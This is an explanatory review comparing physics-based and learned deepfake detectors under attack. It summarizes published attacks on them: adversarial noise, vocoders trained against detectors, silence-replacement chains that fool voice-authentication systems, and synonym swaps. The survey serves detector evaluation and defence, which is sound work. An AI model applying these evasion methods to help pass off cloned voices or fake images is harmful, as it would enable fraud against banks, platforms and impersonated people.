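# Physical-constraint detectors and learned-artifact detectors under adversarial optimization

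## The two kinds of detector and what it means to optimize against them

Synthetic media are speech, images and video that a machine-learning model, the *generator*, produces and that people may mistake for real recordings. A *detector* takes a file and returns a score for how synthetic it looks, and whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and treats everything above it as fake. Journalists, content moderators and forensic examiners use such tools. A missed fake lets a fraud or hoax through, and *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of image detectors, notes that a false alarm can harm a real person.

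A *physical-constraint detector* tests whether content respects a limit of the real process that should have generated it. For example, it might test whether a human throat could have produced a voice, or whether a lens could have formed a photograph. A *learned-artifact detector* is a classifier trained on real and generated examples, and it relies on whatever statistical traces separate them. Forgers adjust their fakes to get past both kinds, and it is still unclear which kind holds up better.

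When a person speaks, air from the lungs passes the vocal cords and then a passage formed by the throat, tongue, jaw and lips, and the shape of the passage determines which frequencies are strong. Blue, Warren and colleagues (2022), in *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?*, used this to detect cloned voices. From the frequencies in a clip, they estimated how wide the passage must have been at each point, and they flagged clips that implied a passage no human has. RawNet2, a neural network for the same job, takes in the raw waveform and outputs a score. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained it on 251,154 clips, half real and half synthetic, without having to specify what a synthetic clip sounds like.

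For images, Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, used the rule that parallel lines receding from a camera meet at a single vanishing point in the photograph. In 25 kitchens generated by DALL·E 2, the lines between the floor tiles converged properly, but the edges of the counter, which should have converged at the same point, converged somewhere else. CNNSpot, one learned detector, is a classifier trained on pictures from a single generator, ProGAN. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that, with careful augmentation of the training data, it also worked on related generators absent from that data.

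A learned-artifact detector uses whatever separates real from synthetic examples in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with synthesis. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and spoofed speech, the real clips have longer silences at the start and end. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that a model using only the length of the opening silence performs well above chance. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an image collection in which every real picture shared one JPEG compression table and every synthetic picture shared another, so a program could sort them from the file header alone. A detector trained on such data may score very well without learning anything about synthesis.

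Some detectors use physical features or assumptions but learn from examples what looks fake. *Detecting Deepfakes via Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2026) uses physics terms and builds in rough assumptions about smoothness and shading, but training examples still determine what counts as abnormal, so it belongs with the learned detectors. Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, measured 36 quantities with clear physiological meanings, such as breath length and pitch, then trained a classifier on examples to identify which values look fake. They concede that their results do not show whether the differences come from physiology or from the datasets. A detector's type depends less on whether its features have physical names than on whether the line between possible and impossible is set by the physics of the body or lens, or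 learned from labelled fakes.

### A limit, an instrument and a threshold

Every physical test has three parts: a physical limit, an instrument that estimates the relevant quantity from the file, and a threshold that separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones. In the voice test, the limit is anatomy. The instrument is a model of the airway as a chain of tubes, which the researchers fit to the sound of two neighbouring phonemes (the basic units of speech). The threshold comes from the widths they measured in real speakers. In the kitchen test, the limit is the geometry of projection. A camera with focal length *f* sends a point at (X, Y, Z) to (fX/Z, fY/Z), so parallel lines that recede from the camera converge in the image. The instrument is a person marking edges and a formula that finds the point closest to all of them. The threshold is a judgement, since small deviations may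 come from careless marking or lens distortion.

A forger cannot change anatomy or optics, but a physical-constraint detector examines only a file, not the throat or scene it supposedly recorded. The forger therefore needs a file that the detector accepts, which is easier than obeying the physical limit. The detector relies on a simplified model of the physics. The tube model of the throat, for example, ignores the energy that air loses to friction and to the throat's soft walls, and it is anatomically correct only for vowels. The detector's threshold must also allow for measurement error on genuine files. And sometimes the detector has nothing to measure, as when a picture contains no straight edges.

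The threshold is also the part most likely to reflect the quirks of particular fakes. Blue and colleagues tuned theirs partly on clips from one voice-cloning tool, and the tuned version then failed on clips from another, even though the physical limits of the human throat were the same. They could recover detection only by deriving new thresholds from the new tool's output. This does not refute the hypothesized physical limit, but it makes the detector look rather like a learned one.

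Once someone writes a physical check as a formula, the formula can serve as a training target. *ControlVP* (2025) does this for perspective. It introduces a loss, a number that training reduces, which falls as the edges in a generated picture line up with proper vanishing points. The goal was better-looking buildings, not evasion, but a forger could use the same loss to evade a detector that checks perspective.

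### AUC, EER and the vocoder

Two measures of detector performance recur in this literature. The *AUC* is the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more fake than a random real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The *equal error rate*, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate, so 0% is perfect and 50% is guessing. Many papers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items passed, where 50% is guessing.

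Cui and colleagues attacked the detector RawNet2 with a two-stage speech synthesizer. One model turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound carries at each frequency over time, and the *vocoder* turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Attackers target the vocoder because it produces the final samples that a detector analyzes. On speech from the ordinary vocoder, RawNet2 had an AUC of 0.97 and an EER of 5.8%, meaning that at the balanced threshold it wrongly flagged about 6% of real clips and missed about 6% of fakes. After the researchers retrained the vocoder against RawNet2, the AUC fell to 0.65 and the EER rose to 39.1%.

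Even an EER that high can flatter a detector under attack, because the analyst finds the balanced threshold afterwards, with the attacked files in hand. A detector in the field keeps the threshold it had. For a vocoder trained against two detectors at once, the same paper reports an EER of 43.9% for RawNet2, which sounds like a detector that still catches over half the fakes. Its table of individual decisions has RawNet2 catching 7% of them and passing 95% of the real clips. (Those two rates average to 51%, a little below the balanced accuracy of 55% that the paper prints, so one of the figures is slightly off. The practical picture is the same.)

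### Four kinds of pressure

*Optimization pressure* is any process that changes generated content so that a detector's score moves towards "real". It comes in four forms, which differ in what the forger has to know and how often the forger has to repeat the work.

The simplest way to optimize against a detector is to edit one finished file until it passes. The edit may be a computed pattern of changes too small to notice, or it may be crude. *Déjà VAE* reports that one resize and JPEG re-save, or a mild blur, lowers the performance of trained image detectors by 19–27 points. The forger doesn't need access to the generator but must repeat the editing for each file.

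When the generator is trained against the detector, the optimization happens before any clip is generated. Cui and colleagues kept RawNet2 frozen and added its output, with a small weight of 0.05, to the vocoder's usual training objective. This penalized the vocoder whenever RawNet2 classified its speech as synthetic, while the usual objective kept the speech sounding right. After training, every clip the vocoder produces is already adapted to the detector, with no extra computation and no added noise for someone else to find.

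Detectors can become less effective even when no one is trying to evade them. Developers improve generators because customers want better speech and pictures, and some of the traces that detectors rely on disappear as a result. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of how speech detectors reach their decisions, observes that many differences in speaking rate, pauses and articulation have become less pronounced as synthesis has improved. This probably affects the two kinds of detector differently. A generator's fingerprint depends on its weights and sampling procedure, as *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* explains, so it shifts with every release, even if the new pictures don't depict the world any more accurately. A perspective error goes away only when the generator gets perspective right. Farid expected that this might be just a matter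 of time, given the improvement already seen in larger models.

The remaining route is to copy a trace from a real recording. Most face swaps, voice conversions and retouched photographs start from genuine material, and part of its signal can survive in the fake as an *inherited trace*. A detector can then measure the trace correctly and still give the wrong answer. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows this with images in which a generator repainted one region. Repainting tools typically pass the whole image through a neural compressor, which disturbs the camera sensor's faint noise pattern everywhere, and detectors that look for this disturbance succeed. When the researchers restored the original pixels around the repainted region, the noise pattern returned there and those detectors failed, though no one had computed a gradient or queried a detector. A related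 attack, *ISPCloak* (2026), imitates the processing inside a camera instead of copying its results.

Copying a real heartbeat or sensor pattern into a fake works especially well against physical tests, because a test that treats such a signal as proof of authenticity also accepts a copy. A learned detector trained only on the marks of synthesis may be unaffected by the signal.

### A limit that binds every test

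One mathematical result applies to both kinds of detector. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved it in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to study machine-written text, but they state it for any two distributions, so it also covers real and generated recordings.

The result depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the distributions of real and generated files. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible files, between the probability that a generated file is in the set and the probability that a real one is. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

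Now take any detector and any threshold. The files that score above the threshold are a set, so the share of fakes in it (the true-positive rate, TPR) can exceed the share of real items in it (the false-positive rate, FPR) by at most TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV, and TPR ≤ 1.

Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The best possible curve starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that shape is

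AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, any detector's AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Because TPR − FPR is at most TV, its balanced accuracy, (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, is at most (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60, and its EER is at least 40%. Catching 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of real items requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The argument doesn't depend on how the detector computes its score, so it also applies to detectors with a physical interpretation. Physical measurement can even make detection harder, because it reduces a file to a few numbers, such as fifteen airway widths or the position of a vanishing point, and discarding information cannot increase the distance between two distributions. The forger has to match only those readings, not the whole file. If the files are far apart but the readings have a TV of 0.2, the physical test can reach an AUROC of at most 0.68, while some other detector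 might do very well.

The theorem does not establish how small TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better generators come closer to the human distribution, and they offer two pieces of evidence. In a toy language where TV could be calculated exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For the GPT-2 family, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and found that the estimated distance from human web text fell as the models grew. But grouping can lower TV and cannot raise it, so those estimates are lower bounds, and a drop in them does not prove that TV itself fell. This evidence also concerns only text. For a voice clone that always implies an impossible throat, TV would be close to 1 and the bound would be no obstacle to detection.

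Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may see many samples from the same source. With *n* independent samples, the distance between the two joint distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, and a detector that compares the likelihoods of the two hypotheses attains the best possible AUC. This is correct, and it helps a platform examining an account with a thousand uploads. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that independence is a strong assumption, since the sentences of one document are related, and that a teacher cannot demand many essays from a student. Someone judging a single leaked recording likewise cannot demand more samples.

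The other objection is that generators use pseudorandom numbers, so in principle their outputs form a sparse set that a real process would almost never hit, which makes TV nearly 1. But if the forger hides the random seed, no detector with realistic computing power could recognize that set, so the bound still holds for such detectors, with a negligible correction.

A detector's accuracy also gives a lower bound on TV. When Cui and colleagues used their vocoder to attack RawNet2, AASIST, a detector that played no part in the attack, still had a balanced accuracy of 79% on the same speech. By the inequality above, TV was then at least 0.58 (ignoring sampling error), and a detector that made full use of that difference could have had an AUC of up to 0.91. RawNet2's was 0.65. The fakes were therefore still distinguishable from real speech, and the attack had exploited a blind spot particular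 to RawNet2. Measuring something else can help with a blind spot, and a physical test might be useful for this, but no test can distinguish real speech from fake once TV is zero.

### Why a physical test might last longer

The traces that learned detectors use are mostly flaws. A forger has every reason to remove them, because doing so helps evade detection without reducing quality. In the vocoder attack, the speech improved. Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how far a set of clips lies from real speech, fell from 31.25 for the original vocoder to 22.95 after training against one detector and 17.81 after training against two.

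A physical test could do better if it were hard for a forger to pass. Obeying the limit might take a lot of computing time. Blue and colleagues estimated that building their vocal-tract check into a vocoder's training would stretch it from about six days to about 130. The property might also be a *conserved feature*, one that an attacker cannot change without defeating the purpose of the attack. Or the defender might hold a secret, such as a particular camera's noise fingerprint or a random pattern of light cast on the scene, so that the forger does not know which reading to aim for.

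None of this is unique to physics. A learned detector could also be hard to beat, and a defender can keep one secret. A physical limit that is easy to satisfy is just another loss term, as ControlVP shows for vanishing points. The hypothesis to test on the individual cases is therefore that physical tests should outlast learned ones where difficulty, purpose or secrecy protects them, and should otherwise fall about as fast.

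There is some general support for this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on defending language models against malicious instructions, concludes that the defences which survive determined attack tend to exploit properties the adversary "cannot cheaply manipulate". Direct measurements are scarcer. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which covers tampered sensor readings, not media, reviews recent attacks on learned detectors and finds that physics has mostly helped attackers, who use physical consistency to keep false data plausible. The review found no measurements of how much a hard physical constraint narrows the attacker's options.

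### What a claim of robustness has to show

Researchers usually test a detector on fakes that nobody designed to beat it. Research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong, shows that accuracy on such fakes can be a poor guide to accuracy under attack. A *white-box* attacker has the classifier's internals and can compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which a small change to each pixel or audio sample would move the score. A *black-box* attacker has no such access and works from the classifier's outputs or from a substitute model. An *adaptive attack* is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

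Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that were accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year and claimed to be robust to white-box attack. Seven depended on *gradient masking*, which makes the attacker's gradient useless but leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. Some defences contained a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or blew up. The researchers got around each obstacle, for instance by replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by averaging over the randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

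For example, one defence that recoded pixel values as strings of zeros and ones, combined with training on adversarial examples, had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, worse than the same kind of training without the recoding. The original evaluation already contained a hint of the problem, because adversarial examples borrowed from a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, even though that attack used less information than the one that left accuracy at 80%.

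That is one of five warning signs in their paper. The others are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks that fail even when allowed unlimited distortion, random guessing that finds examples the gradient misses, and attack success that does not rise when larger changes are allowed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of real robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that it is not proof, because the signs miss some cases of masking.

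By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by its own authors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they took from the main conferences, using only known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, or had optimized a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer might have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, and they do not say that the ideas are worthless. Athalye and colleagues, however, could not reduce the robustness claimed for the two defences in their set that relied on adversarial training alone, although the better of these kept only 47% accuracy.

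These were classifiers of everyday images, and the attackers could change each picture only a little. A media forger is less constrained, because the fake need not stay close to any given file as long as it has the right face, or the right words in the right voice. Physical detectors are also prone to accidental gradient masking, because their measurements tend to include steps that no gradient passes through. Blue and colleagues first run speech through transcription software, then through a program that aligns the text with the sound, and they say their method is not differentiable from end to end. If a standard attack fails on such a pipeline, the physical limit may be hard to satisfy, or the attacker may only have lost the gradient during transcription.

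The work of Athalye and colleagues implies a minimum standard for claims of robustness. A detector's developers should state what the attacker knows and can do, including at least knowledge of the design and training method and the ability to submit queries. They should make a testable claim that specifies the accuracy, the limit on the changes allowed and the attacker's level of access. They should also test the final version against an attack built for it, and repeat this if they change the detector. Even this shows only that one attempt failed, and a defence is robust only if no attack can succeed.

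They add a rule that bears on the argument that a detector helps by making forgery harder. If two defences are equally robust but one takes ten times as long to attack, its robustness "has not increased". By that standard, 130 days of training is weak evidence of robustness, since better hardware or a cleverer shortcut can shorten it. But cheaper computing doesn't reduce a loss of quality in the fake itself, such as a less convincing voice or a weaker resemblance.

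## Learned detectors of generated images and speech under attack

Researchers have tested learned detectors under every kind of pressure described above, whether by editing finished files, retraining the generator, or only collecting fakes already in circulation. Their results are the baseline that a physical test would have to beat.

### Carlini and Farid's five attacks

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked the CNNSpot classifier. Its developers had fine-tuned a standard image-recognition network on 720,000 images, half real and half generated by ProGAN, and had blurred and compressed some of them to make it robust to ordinary handling. On a test set of 94,036 images, CNNSpot had an AUC of 0.97, which stayed above 0.94 when the images were blurred or compressed.

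Four of the attacks were white-box. One changed as few pixels as possible and moved each colour value by at most 1 out of 255, which is too small to see. With the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of real photographs, changing 1% of the pixels let half of the fakes through, and changing 4% let about 90% through. Another attack fixed the size of the change in advance and pushed the detector's score as far towards "real" as possible. When it could change every pixel by one step, the detector's AUC fell to 0.0005.

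Both of these attacks need a new computation for each picture, which takes under a tenth of a second. The other two white-box attacks need only one computation for all pictures. One adds a small, plainly visible square of noise covering 1% of the picture. It made almost any fake pass as real and lowered the AUC to 0.085. The other uses a single setting inside StyleGAN, a face generator, that controls fine details such as freckles. The resulting faces look as realistic as before, but CNNSpot's AUC on them fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

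For the black-box attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own classifier on ProGAN images. It was smaller than CNNSpot and performed worse, with an AUC of 0.85. Images altered to fool this classifier also fooled CNNSpot, reducing its AUC from 0.96 to 0.22.

An AUC of 0.0005 means that the detector ranks almost every altered fake as more real than almost every photograph. Reversing its score would separate the two nearly perfectly, so the total variation distance between the altered fakes and the photographs must be close to 1. A defender who knew about the attack could flag images that score as implausibly real, and the forger could respond by stopping the optimization once the score falls in the range of ordinary photographs. The AUC therefore measures how easily the forger can steer this detector, and is not evidence that the fakes resemble photographs.

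CNNSpot was also much easier to fool than an object classifier of the same architecture, which takes changes more than sixteen times larger to reduce to chance. When the researchers averaged the changes that fooled CNNSpot, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8-pixel blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected a JPEG artifact in the training data but had not confirmed it. If they were right, CNNSpot had partly learned an artifact of how the image files were saved.

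### Image detectors since 2020

Both the generators and the detectors have changed since then. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on images from four text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion XL. The seven included CNNSpot, retrained on the new images, and three detectors built on CLIP, a general-purpose network that matches images with captions. Developers adopted CLIP in the hope of learning features less tied to one generator.

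In the white-box test, AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. These results overstate the damage a forger would do, for two reasons. The researchers altered the real photographs too, pushing them towards "fake", whereas a forger alters only the fakes. They also allowed changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, compared with one step in Carlini and Farid's test, and they decline to call such changes imperceptible. The altered pictures' structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.63, where 1 means identical structure.

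In the black-box test, which is more informative about practice, Eddoubi and colleagues computed the changes against six detectors and tested them on the seventh. The seventh detector's AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector they left out. Halving the permitted change to 8 steps still removed 65% of the AUC on average. Random noise of the same sizes removed only 10–16%, so damage to the picture alone doesn't explain the loss.

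They then altered pictures against all seven detectors and tested them on five others that independent groups had trained. One fell from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.34 and another from 0.78 to 0.15. The other three lost 20% to 25% of their AUC, and because none had started above 0.89, they ended well short of useful. In a demonstration on a single image, a fake that moved the stock market in 2023, noise computed on one open detector changed the rating from the commercial service Sightengine from 70% fake to 91% real.

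Eddoubi and colleagues present their altered pictures as a test that can show a detector is not robust but cannot show that it is, since a detector that passes may still be fooled by an attack built for it.

A detector can be vulnerable even if it was not trained on examples of fakes. AEROBLADE and a few similar methods pass an image through the autoencoder that image generators use for compression and measure the reconstruction error, on the theory that generated images are reconstructed more accurately. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacks the reconstruction error itself. These detectors use a fixed formula, as physical tests do, so a fixed formula is evidently not enough to protect a physical test. AEROBLADE's formula measures a property of generators, and no constraint from the scene or the camera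 forces a forger to preserve that property.

### Why an attack on one detector fools another

Carlini and Farid attribute the transfer of adversarial images to similarity between classifiers. Two networks that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between real and fake, so an image pushed across one boundary tends to cross the other. Their test was an easy case for transfer, however, because their own classifier and CNNSpot were variants of the same architecture and were both trained on ProGAN images.

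Eddoubi and colleagues found that image changes computed on one CLIP-based detector removed at least 78% of the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors, but at most 5.5% of the AUC of CNNSpot and its close relative. Changes computed on CNNSpot severely degraded the relative but had little effect on two of the CLIP-based detectors. The retrained CNNSpot and one of the CLIP-based detectors had been trained on the same collection, yet an attack on either reduced the other's AUC by no more than about 7%. Whether an attack transfers seems to depend more on which features the networks extract from a picture than on which pictures they were trained on.

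A simplified model shows why attacking several detectors at once gets around this. Suppose each detector scores an image *x* by a weighted sum of its pixel values, *w*·*x*. Among changes of length ε, moving directly against the weights *w* lowers the score most, by ε|*w*|. The same change lowers the score of another detector, with weights *v*, by ε|*v*|cos θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and *v*. The attack therefore transfers to the extent that the two detectors weight the pixels similarly.

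Now let every detector's weights be a shared part plus a private part, with the private parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other, and twice as long as it. An attack on a single detector then has cos θ = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 with any other. If the attacker averages the weights of six detectors, the private parts partly cancel and the shared part stays, and cos θ with an unseen seventh rises to

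1 / (√(1 + 4/6) × √5) ≈ 0.35.

With very many detectors it approaches 1/√5, or about 0.45. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave roughly like them for small changes. The model fits the finding by Eddoubi and colleagues that the attack on six detectors worked on every held-out one without any knowledge of its architecture. It also implies that an attacker who practises on other detectors can remove only what the target has in common with them, so a detector that measured something none of the others measured would be unaffected until someone attacked it directly.

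Attacks transfer less consistently between speech detectors. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, computed small changes to audio against one detector and tried them on others. They found the approach unworkable, and several detectors were entirely unaffected. The vocoder that Cui and colleagues trained against RawNet2 transferred much better.

### A vocoder trained against its detector

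The usual training objective of a vocoder, *L*<sub>V</sub>, rewards it for reproducing recorded speech. Cui and colleagues added a second term:

*L* = *L*<sub>V</sub> + λ*L*<sub>D</sub>, where *L*<sub>D</sub> is the average of −log(1 − *D*(*x*)).

Here *x* is a clip the vocoder has just produced, and *D*(*x*) is the frozen detector's estimate of the probability that the clip is synthetic. A clip contributes 4.6 to *L*<sub>D</sub> when *D*(*x*) is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 0.01 when it is 1%. The vocoder can therefore reduce *L*<sub>D</sub> most by improving the clips that the detector rates most likely to be synthetic. Once a clip passes as real, its term nearly vanishes, and the ordinary objective dominates. To attack several detectors, the researchers replaced *L*<sub>D</sub> with a weighted sum of such terms, one for each detector.

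They started from a finished vocoder, left the model that turns text into spectrograms alone, and measured the equal error rates of three detectors:

| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.85% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

Although TSSD was not used to train the middle vocoder, it did about as badly as RawNet2. Adding TSSD as an explicit target raised its error rate by only five more points. AASIST was never a target and did better, but its error rate still rose from near zero to above 20%.

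Some of this transfer may come from the set-up. The synthetic speech used to train all three detectors came from one synthesizer, built around the original vocoder, so any substantial change to that vocoder, even for an unrelated reason, would make its speech unlike the training data. Cui and colleagues did not test a vocoder given the same extra training without the detector's term, so it's hard to say how much of AASIST's drop in performance comes from the attack rather than from unfamiliar speech. They note that using only one synthesizer is a limitation.

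The missing comparison also matters for the most surprising result, that the attack improved the speech. Fréchet audio distance fell, and twenty expert listeners rated speech from both retrained vocoders as more realistic than speech from the original. The researchers suggest that detectors rely on subtle flaws that people also dislike, so a vocoder trained to evade the detector removes them. They call this a possible explanation that needs further work.

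The improvement in speech is plausible. Vocoders of this type already train against a classifier that learns to distinguish their output from recordings, and a frozen detector adds a second classifier with different sensitivities. The form of the attack probably helps too. Carlini and Farid could compute a separate noise pattern for each picture, which can mask a trace without removing it. A vocoder uses the same weights for every sentence, and its usual objective penalizes anything that makes the speech sound wrong, so removing the flaw is often the easiest way to satisfy both that objective and the detector. Extra training on the spectrogram model's output could also have improved the speech, with or without the detector.

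The cause hardly matters to a forger, because evading detection did not reduce quality and the training needed only a workstation with a single consumer graphics card.

### Attacks that need no gradient

All the attacks so far used a gradient from some detector, though not always the target. A forger can also work out which cues detectors rely on and remove them without a gradient, so keeping the detector secret or masking its gradients does not prevent this attack.

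Kassis and Hengartner attacked voice authentication, in which a bank asks a caller to repeat a random phrase and then checks the voice, the words and whether the speaker is human. They studied speech detectors and synthesizers and listed cues that probably distinguish machine speech. Synthetic clips lack room echo and the breath and microphone hiss before and after the words, their pauses are too quiet, and they carry a characteristic machine noise. They then built a chain of ordinary signal-processing steps that suppress or replace each cue. One step replaces the opening and closing silence with silence from real recordings of the same person, so the fake carries a trace of a real recording.

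They applied the chain to 474 good-quality fake clips. The share of these clips that thirteen detectors accepted rose from between 2% and 4% to between 12% and 66%. A newer detector, trained on noisy audio to cope with phone lines, was the most robust, but its acceptance rate still rose from 1.9% to 11.6%. The last step in the chain uses a gradient from a speaker-recognition model, but the six steps before it had already raised the thirteen detectors' acceptance rates to between 11% and 68%.

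Replacing the silence alone raised the acceptance rate of twelve of the thirteen detectors, in one case from 2% to 16%. The silences in ASVspoof exposed the same weakness. Removing the silence entirely did not help the forger, because the detectors then rejected nearly everything, including real speech.

A 12% acceptance rate understates the risk to a bank, because callers get several tries. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Kassis and Hengartner estimate that an attacker with six attempts would get past a complete system with the most robust detector 16% to 43% of the time, depending on the speaker check. This assumes independent attempts, so the real figure would be lower if some feature of a particular cloned voice causes each rejection. Carlini and Farid note that someone who needs a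 convincing portrait, but no particular one, can likewise keep generating until one passes. Against a detector that catches 90% of fakes, this would take ten attempts on average.

The signal processing made the fakes sound less like the person they imitated. When Kassis and Hengartner played people a real clip and a fake clip of the same person, 30% judged the ordinary fake to be a different speaker, and 50% judged the processed fake to be one. For two real clips of one person, the figure was 18%. The test had only twenty participants, but this loss of resemblance could slow a forger down, and Cui and colleagues' vocoder did not cause it.

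A forger can fool a speech detector by changing only the script. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 sentences and synthesized both versions. The swap changed how AASIST-2, an open detector, classified up to 5.7% of the sentences. They then automated the search for substitutions, keeping only those that preserved meaning and grammar and moved the detector's score towards "real". For one cloned voice, this cut AASIST-2's accuracy from 94% to 17%.

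The attack's effect depends heavily on the pairing of detector and voice. RawNet2 still caught every fake in one of the voices. One commercial detector's catch rate fell from 95% to 32% on clips in an OpenAI voice (the paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 100%, but its results table gives 95%), but the same detector still caught 98% of clips from another synthesizer after the attack. A rival commercial detector never fell below 96%. That high rate may reflect a bias toward flagging clips as fake rather than robustness, since both commercial detectors also tended to flag genuine speech.

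Nguyen and colleagues point to the training data to explain why wording affects detectors that receive only sound. In the ASVspoof 2019 collection, from which most open speech detectors learn, the fake clips have longer and less predictable sentences than the real ones. A detector can pick up on that difference as readily as on the silences. Different words also produce different sounds, and some of them may suit a given synthesizer better.

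### Losses without an attacker

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how detectors perform when nobody is targeting them. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users and visitors to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. People then labelled each item, tracing it to its source where they could.

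Nine open detectors that had scored AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on their own test data scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this collection. AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and RawNet2 from 0.99 to 0.53. When Cui and colleagues attacked the same two architectures, trained on different data, with a vocoder designed to beat them, AASIST kept an AUC of 0.87 and RawNet2 0.65. Real-world material therefore reduced performance more than a deliberate laboratory attack did, which suggests that many of these detectors had learned patterns specific to their test collections.

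The collection is harder to classify than a random sample of the internet because people tend to submit items they can't judge for themselves, which makes both the real and the fake ones unusually confusing. Background music, which often accompanies fakes, also cut the accuracy of speech detectors by 18 points even after further training on the new material, mostly because they missed more fakes.

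Commercial detectors did better. The best reached 89% accuracy for audio, 82% for images and 78% for video, all below the 90% that Chandra and colleagues treat as the minimum for trained human analysts. The audio figure probably overstates the detectors' accuracy, because when no source established whether a clip was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they thought it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

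Eddoubi and colleagues found the same kind of loss. Before they retrained CNNSpot, its AUC on unaltered images from the newer text-to-image models was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

### What retraining restores

Defenders can collect new fakes and retrain a learned detector on them, which often improves accuracy on unaltered fakes. Chandra and colleagues trained the open detectors further on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. Among the speech detectors, AASIST's score rose from 0.43 to 0.91 and RawNet2's from 0.53 to 0.88. The best image detector reached only 0.73 and the other two 0.56, which the researchers attribute to the small number of images available for training. The test items came from the same year and sources as the training items, so the gains are weak evidence of how long a retrained detector would remain accurate.

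Retraining raised CNNSpot's accuracy on newer images from 0.46 to 0.99 but did not restore its robustness. A white-box attack on the retrained version reduced its accuracy to 0.00, and an attack computed on six other detectors reduced it to 0.26. Eddoubi and colleagues needed up to 18 hours on four processors to retrain each detector, but only 8 hours on one processor to attack the whole group.

*Adversarial training* aims at robustness directly. In each round the defender attacks the current detector and trains it on the altered examples, so that training solves

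min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>|δ| ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where θ stands for the detector's weights, *x* for a picture with correct label *y*, and δ for the worst change within the limit ε. Carlini and Farid doubted that this would do much for forensic detectors, since it gives only limited robustness even in recognizing everyday objects, which they consider an easier problem.

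*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests two trained detectors that, like AEROBLADE, measure how well a generator can reconstruct an image. Training collapsed for DIRE, which compares pixels. Its accuracy under attack was near zero for every generator, and its accuracy on unaltered images also dropped significantly. LaRE², which works on the generator's compressed representation, lost some accuracy on unaltered images but gained modest robustness, with good results for a few generators such as FLUX.

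If a genuine photograph and a fake differ by no more than 2ε, no detector can classify both correctly and be robust to changes of size ε, because the picture halfway between them is within ε of both and would have to be called both real and fake. Unrelated pictures are never this close, but a fake with only a faint generator trace lies very near a picture that a camera might have taken of the same scene. Object recognition seldom has this problem, because no invisible change turns a cat into a dog. The closeness of real and fake images probably explains some of CNNSpot's extreme sensitivity and may have contributed to the collapse of DIRE, though *Fragile Reconstruction* does not test the idea.

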